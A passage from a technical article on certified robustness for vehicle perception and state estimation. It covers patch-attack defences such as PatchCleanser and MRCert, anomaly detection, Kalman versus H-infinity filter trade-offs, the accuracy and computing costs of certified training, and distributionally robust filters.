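Sensors based on different physics are a better source of redundancy. A satellite receiver does not depend on the runway markings, and sunlight does not affect a wheel encoder. An engineer still has to check that no single cause can corrupt more than s of the sensors, and that the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state. A wheel encoder alone, for example, cannot correct an error in the initial position.

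### Certified defences against patches

A patch can have any colours and pattern, but it covers a limited area, so a defence can treat parts of one image as separate sensors. Suppose an engineer cuts the image into five vertical strips and trains a separate network on each strip to estimate the aircraft's position. A patch narrower than a strip overlaps at most two strips. At least three estimates are then unaffected, and the error of the median of all five is no larger than the largest error among the unaffected estimates. However, each network has to estimate the position from only a fifth of the image.

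PatchCleanser, a defence for classifiers that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, keeps more of the image. It blacks out one square at a time. The squares, called masks, overlap so that any patch of the assumed size fits entirely inside at least one of them. For images of 128 by 128 pixels and patches of 20 by 20, Saxena and colleagues use 36 masks of 38 by 38 pixels.

To certify a clean image, the software classifies it under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, which takes 666 predictions. If all of them are correct, no single patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. At run time, the software first applies each mask on its own. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it tests each mask whose prediction differs from the majority by adding every other mask in turn. If a mask's prediction never changes, the software returns that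 prediction. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the clean image is a certified stop sign and someone adds a patch. Some mask, M, covers the patch completely, so the image under M is the same as it would be without the patch. The prediction under M is therefore "stop", and it remains "stop" with any second mask. If all the single-mask predictions agree, they must agree on "stop". If the majority prediction is wrong, the prediction under M differs from it and passes the test. A mask with a wrong prediction can't pass, because adding M changes the prediction to "stop". The final answer is therefore "stop", whatever the patch looks like.

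The proof needs a classifier that still works when two squares of the image are covered. Saxena and colleagues found that masks near the border of a traffic sign raised the smaller network's error to about 3%, but the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. After they trained both networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, the certified share rose from 1.7% to 53.5% for the smaller network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for the larger. With the defence running, the larger network classified 85.7% of the attacked signs correctly, up from 74.6% before the new training. These results come from 2,000 test images. The attack targeted the undefended network, so a patch designed against the defence could cause more errors, but the certified figures hold for every patch of the assumed size.

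The ImageNet figures for a patch covering 2% of the image are similar. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports the PatchCleanser result. Zhou and colleagues report the results for MRCert and for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser.

| Defence | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
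| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims 75.5% with a method that uses only one round of masks. The masks are arranged so that each possible patch is covered by a fixed number of them, such as six. If the predictions disagree, the software returns a label that appears exactly six times. The paper's four theorems concern where to place the masks and don't prove that this rule returns the right label. A patch could leave the true label with seven predictions and a wrong label with exactly six, and the rule would then return the wrong label. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with the figures in the table.

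MRCert can certify answers for images that already contain a patch. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE certify clean images in advance, but a moving vehicle has only the image that just arrived, which may already contain a patch. Without the true label, these older methods have to check whether all the masked predictions match the unmasked one. If a patch has changed the predicted label of an image that was certified when clean, they can't all match, because the mask over the patch restores the original label. The older methods therefore never certify such an image, even if they classify it correctly. MRCert combines up to four masks and certifies an answer if it would stay the same with one more patch. That is enough because removing the existing patch also counts as changing the image in one place. In tests with real attacks on ImageNet, MRCert returned a correct, certified answer for 35.1% of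 the images whose predicted label had been changed by a patch covering 0.5% of the image, and for 24.8% when the patch covered 2%.

Researchers have also extended patch certificates to networks that label every pixel. However, *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) demonstrates certificates for possibly patched inputs only when the patch covers 0.1% of the image. All these certificates assume a patch size in advance, and most allow only one patch. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing defence they tested could certify any image against two 48-by-48-pixel patches, which together cover 9% of the image. A shadow across half the runway would be far outside the set of changes these certificates assume.

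### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also try to detect abnormal inputs and stop relying on them, rather than recover the right answer. To do this with masks, the software compares the prediction for the whole image with the prediction under each single mask, and raises an alarm if any of them differ. If the clean image gets the right label under every single mask, then any patch that changes the label sets off the alarm, because the mask over the patch restores the right label. This condition is easier to meet than PatchCleanser's, which involves pairs of masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such certificates to images that the classifier gets wrong or labels differently under different masks.

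But on the road, an input may be unsafe even when the detector raises no alert. If the clean image did not meet the condition, a patch might produce the same wrong label under every mask, and the vehicle cannot check the condition because it has no clean image.

Other detectors calculate how unusual an input or output is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Comparing the network's output with the vehicle's dynamics catches sudden errors. If the aircraft moves at most 0.02 m sideways per step and the perception error is at most 0.40 m, successive outputs can differ by at most 0.82 m, so a jump of 5 m proves that an assumption has failed. A slow error is much harder to detect. If the output shifts by 0.02 m at each step while the aircraft does not move sideways, the error reaches 2 m after ten seconds. A real drift could produce the same outputs, so no test on the outputs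 alone can distinguish the two cases.

A detector that scores how much each image differs from the training data can catch thick fog if the training images were all clear. It can miss an ordinary-looking scene that the network gets wrong, such as a road with a patch that resembles dirt. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an input change that alters the network's output while keeping the image's score below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but raises more false alarms. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. That rate is estimated from familiar scenes and may be quite different in a new environment.

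A worst-case guarantee would require proof that every harmful input in a stated set raises an alarm in time and that the vehicle stays safe afterwards. The second part can be hard to prove even with a perfect detector. Al Makdah and colleagues note that a filter with zero gain, which ignores the sensor, is the least sensitive to changes in measurement noise. Its error stays bounded because they assume stable dynamics, but a taxiing aircraft's sideways position is not stable in this way. If the estimation error is within 0.42 m when the alarm sounds and the software then ignores the camera, the bound on the error grows by 0.02 m per step and reaches 1.5 m after 5.4 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s can probably brake in that time, but one about to touch down needs another source of position.

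## What do the guarantees cost in accuracy, computation and performance?

Guaranteeing an estimator's performance on adversarial or unmodelled inputs usually makes it perform worse on ordinary ones. A theorem gives the size of this loss for a linear filter, but the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. On the road, the guarantee leaves a vehicle less room to manoeuvre.

### Accuracy against sensitivity

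Al Makdah and colleagues proved an exact trade-off between accuracy and *sensitivity* for linear filters with a fixed gain. A filter's sensitivity is the rate at which its mean squared error rises with the variance of the measurement noise. Among all filters whose error under the expected noise is at most δ, the lowest sensitivity falls strictly as δ rises.

Take a state that shrinks by a tenth at each step,

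x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + w(k), y(k) = x(k) + v(k),

where w has variance 1 and v has variance R. If the filter may use the current measurement, its mean squared error at gain K is

((1 − K)² + K²R) / (1 − 0.81(1 − K)²).

The sensitivity is K²/(1 − 0.81(1 − K)²), the factor that multiplies R. A lower gain lets in less measurement noise but corrects for unexpected movements more slowly.

For R = 1, the Kalman gain is 0.597, which gives an error of 0.597 and a sensitivity of 0.411. Lowering the gain to 0.4 raises the error to 0.734 and cuts the sensitivity to 0.226. The lower gain therefore gives a smaller error once the noise variance exceeds about 1.74. At a variance of 5, the error is 2.24 with the Kalman gain and 1.64 with the lower gain.

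The first part of the reduction adds little error because the error is at its minimum at the Kalman gain, where it changes slowly with K. A gain of 0.55 lowers the sensitivity by 12% and adds only 1% to the error.

Al Makdah and colleagues' formula for the best gain is the Kalman formula with extra variance added to R. For example, a gain of 0.4 is the Kalman gain for a noise variance of 2.9. The less accurate filter in their vehicle simulation was a Kalman filter for a variance of about 3.4, so it predictably did better when the variance rose from 0.1 to 2.5. The trade-off applies only to a filter that isn't adjusted when the noise changes. If the software detected the rain and recalculated the Kalman gain for a variance of 5, the error in the scalar example would be 1.56, lower than with either fixed gain.

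The proof assumes Gaussian noise. When Al Makdah and colleagues used perception errors from the CARLA driving simulator, which were not Gaussian, the most accurate of six filters was still the most sensitive. Because sensitivity measures an average effect, lowering it does not necessarily help against an attacker. In the scalar example, a single perception error of 1 m moves the estimate by 0.60 m at the Kalman gain and by 0.40 m at the lower gain. But the lower gain gives almost no protection if an attacker keeps the perception error at 1 m, since the estimation error then settles at 0.87 m, compared with 0.94 m at the Kalman gain.

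### Two opposite kinds of robustness

A designer who wants a "robust" filter may expect it to rely less on a doubtful camera. The H∞ filter with equal weights relies on it more, as it did in the earlier example of a drifting position. For the system above, the fixed gain with the smallest worst-case gain is 0.909:

| Gain K | Mean squared error | Sensitivity to noise variance | Squared worst-case gain |
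|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| 0.597 (Kalman) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| 0.909 (H∞) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 |

Moving from the Kalman gain to the H∞ gain doubles the sensitivity, and moving to a gain of 0.4 nearly doubles the squared worst-case gain. Each move improves one kind of robustness and worsens the other, because Al Makdah and colleagues vary only the sensor noise, while the H∞ formulation also includes disturbances to the vehicle's motion.

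The weights Q and R determine which danger matters more. In this system, the gain that minimises the worst case is 1/(1 + 0.1R/Q), which is 0.909 when R = Q and falls to 0.4 when R = 15Q. Leaving both weights at 1 therefore amounts to trusting the camera, so a designer who suspects it has to raise R.

The weights can be set from per-step limits, so that the largest allowed perception error and the largest allowed motion disturbance each count as one unit of energy. With a perception error of up to 0.40 m and a motion disturbance of up to 0.02 m, R is 400 times Q and the gain drops to 0.024. The filter then makes almost no use of the camera. That is sensible here because the vehicle tends to return to the line on its own, which keeps it within 0.20 m anyway.

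A taxiing aircraft has no such tendency, so its strict minimax gain stays at 1 however large R is. A larger R then lowers the gain only if the designer also accepts a γ somewhat above the minimum.

### What a network gives up

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared training methods on the same seven-layer network, using CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right label under every change of at most ε per pixel.

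| Data and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Clean images only | 89.9% | 30.7% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
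| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The network in the first row was trained on clean images to match the outputs of an adversarially trained network, so it is only a stand-in for an ordinarily trained one. The certified networks' clean accuracy is lower than this network's by about 11 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and 36 points at ε = 8/255. At the larger ε, the certified network mislabels nearly half of unaltered images.

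"About 0" for the adversarially trained networks means that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. AutoAttack failed on 72.4% of images at ε = 2/255, so the networks may well be robust on many of them, but a failed attack does not prove robustness. For the certified network at 8/255, accuracy under attack and proven accuracy differ by less than one percentage point. A better verifier could therefore barely raise the proven accuracy, and nearly all the lost accuracy comes from the training.

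Certified training builds a simple bound into the loss. *Interval bound propagation* starts with the range of each pixel and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. Training then penalises the worst output in the final range. The calculation treats the units in a layer as independent, which makes it fast but loose, because it ignores changes that cancel, as with the two pixels at the edge of a moving object. Training on this bound therefore makes the network rely less on such cancellations, even where they would make it more accurate.

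According to Melis and colleagues, training with tighter bounds has consistently worked less well than training with looser ones, and earlier research attributes this to a loss that is discontinuous and harder to minimise. Current methods instead mix the interval bound with a loss computed on attacked images. In their tests on TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues gave the interval bound between 0.05% and 5% of the total. As they reduced this share, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The mixed loss is no longer a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

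These mixtures have improved accuracy for small ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training on interval bounds alone gives 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy, compared with 79.2% and 65.1% in the table. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 35.3% to 35.8%. SortNet, a specialised network whose outputs can't change by more than the largest pixel change, does better at 8/255, with 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats networks with such built-in limits as the best for this setting.

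Smoothed classifiers show a similar loss of accuracy, although their ℓ2 radii are not comparable with the limits above. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 32.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists certified accuracies of 45.0% at a radius of 1.0 and 28.0% at 2.0 for a 2020 method that combines smoothing with adversarial training.

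All these networks are classifiers. Nobody can convert an 11-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 into metres of position error, so an engineer has to measure the loss again for each perception network.

### Computing time

Smoothing has to run the network on many noisy copies of every frame. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, a vehicle that processes ten images a second has time for only about 90 copies of each, which limits the certifiable radius to 0.73 for σ = 0.5. Hardware has improved since 2019, but some recent methods also run a large image-generating network to remove the noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* claims a 9- to 12-fold speedup over these methods, with lower certified accuracy on ImageNet.

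A network with certified training runs as fast as any other network of its size. The extra computation goes into training, where each step needs an attack and an interval bound, and into the proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that allows each verifier up to six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100. Most entrants used a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At that limit, checking an hour of driving at ten images a second would take 90 days.

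If the network is small, bounds that need less computation can be calculated fast enough to use while a vehicle is moving, as GUARDIAN's were. Closed-loop proofs take far more computation, over 1,000 GPU-hours for one braking benchmark, but engineers only have to repeat a proof if the system changes.

### Half a lane

A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has 0.8 m of space on each side. If the certified limit on its estimation error is 0.4 m, the controller has to keep the *estimated* position within 0.4 m of the centre, so the guarantee takes up half the space. The controller has to leave this margin on every frame, even if the error is usually only 0.1 m. In a lane 3.0 m wide, the car would have 0.55 m on each side and could use only 0.15 m of it.

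The lost space also limits speed. At 30 m/s, a car whose heading is 1° off drifts sideways at about 0.52 m/s. Starting from the centre, it drifts 0.8 m in 1.5 seconds but 0.4 m in only 0.76 seconds. To keep the original 1.5 seconds for a correction, the car would have to slow to 15 m/s.

Once the error limit exceeds 0.8 m, a car estimated to be in the centre of its lane might be over either line, so no steering command is safe for every possible position. The controller can then only stop or hand over to a system with a better estimate.

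If the certified limit is loose, a better proof can recover some of this space without any change to the network. Tightening the limit from 0.4 to 0.2 m restores a quarter of the car's original space.

### Filters between Kalman and H∞

Some filters aim for protection at a lower price by changing what the worst case means. One is the regret-optimal filter described earlier, whose guarantee *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* (2021) writes as

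E − E₀ < γ²D,

where E and D are the error and disturbance energies, as before, and E₀ is the clairvoyant estimator's error energy. The paper also shows how to turn the design into an ordinary H∞ problem. The *regret* is the smallest value of γ² for which a filter can meet this condition.

Sabag and Hassibi tested their filter on the same scalar system, with the factor 0.9 and equal weights. The table adds two fixed gains for comparison:

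| Filter | Mean squared error | Squared worst-case gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| Regret-optimal | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| Fixed gain 0.7 | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Fixed gain 0.909 (H∞) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

(Sabag and Hassibi give the H∞ filter a mean squared error of 0.94, but a fixed gain of 0.909 achieves the same worst-case gain and regret with 0.84.)

The regret-optimal filter has an 8% higher average error and a 13% lower squared worst-case gain. However, a fixed gain of 0.7 is slightly better on both measures and needs one internal state instead of three, so the regret-optimal filter is better only in regret. Its benefit is greater when predicting an object's next position from its past positions. There the squared worst-case gain falls from 6.04 for the Kalman filter to 4.00, while the mean squared error rises from 3.33 to 3.82.

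Low regret also protects only weakly against misleading camera data, because the clairvoyant estimator can be wrong too. In the scalar example, a steady perception error of 0.40 m puts the clairvoyant estimate off by 0.396 m, so a filter with zero regret would do no better.

A *distributionally robust* filter uses a statistical model of the noise but allows for the model being inaccurate. It minimises the mean squared error for the worst noise distribution within a chosen distance of the model. Most recent versions use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square shift that turns samples from one distribution into samples from the other. For example, two zero-mean Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 are 0.5 apart. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering* (2018) applied this idea one time step at a time.

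In *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite-Horizon*, Kargin, Malik and colleagues (2024) apply it to the noise over a whole run, which allows errors at different times to be related, as they are when a shadow stays in view. Their filter becomes the Kalman filter as the allowed distance, or *radius*, shrinks to zero, and the H∞ filter as the radius grows without limit.

In a tracking example, the worst-case mean squared error was 0.79 for a radius of 0.01, 3.5 for a radius of 1 and 14.8 for a radius of 3. A steady perception error of three standard deviations, equally likely to be left or right, is about 3 away from the model over a long run, so a guarantee that covers it must allow a mean squared error of 14.8. Covering a serious attack therefore makes the guarantee much weaker in this framework too, and the designer still has to choose the radius. The Kalman filter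 did best when the noise really was independent and Gaussian.

Most of the computation is done at the design stage. On a laptop, the exact calculation took 0.65 s for a run of 10 steps and 195 s for 100 steps, and it was not feasible for 1,000. A version for runs of unlimited length took 6.6 s. Its optimal filter has no exact form with a finite number of internal states, but an approximation of degree two came within 0.1% of the optimal worst-case error at every radius tested.

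The designer gives up any limit on the error at a particular moment. Suppose such a filter guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.15 m, and the car in the 3.5 m lane steers so that its estimated position is always central. That guarantee alone allows the error to exceed 0.8 m on as many as 3.5% of steps. At ten steps a second, the car could be over the line on up to 21 of the 600 steps in each minute.

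*WRAP* (Jang, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for existing navigation filters that needs less computation. Its adapter uses past data to update the mean and variance that the filter assumes for each kind of noise. A second part finds the worst variances within a chosen distance and computes the filter gain for those variances. The designer sets this distance separately for the motion and the sensor, and so can distrust the camera without also distrusting the dynamics.

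They tested it on 18 indoor recordings with radio ranging and inertial sensors, none of which they had used to train the adapter. The adapter alone reduced the average position error by 19.8%, and both parts together by 27.4%. The robust step took 0.05 ms on a small embedded computer. In an outdoor test with satellite positioning, most of the accuracy gain came from correcting the mean, but that test reused the adapter's training data.

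Jang and colleagues state that the robust calculation covers one linearised step at a time, with no guarantee for the whole run, and that it does not reject gross outliers. It also leaves the mean as the adapter set it. If a shadow shifts every output 0.4 m to the left, the mean is wrong and only the adapter could correct it. On a taxiing aircraft, the adapter would need a second source of position to do so.
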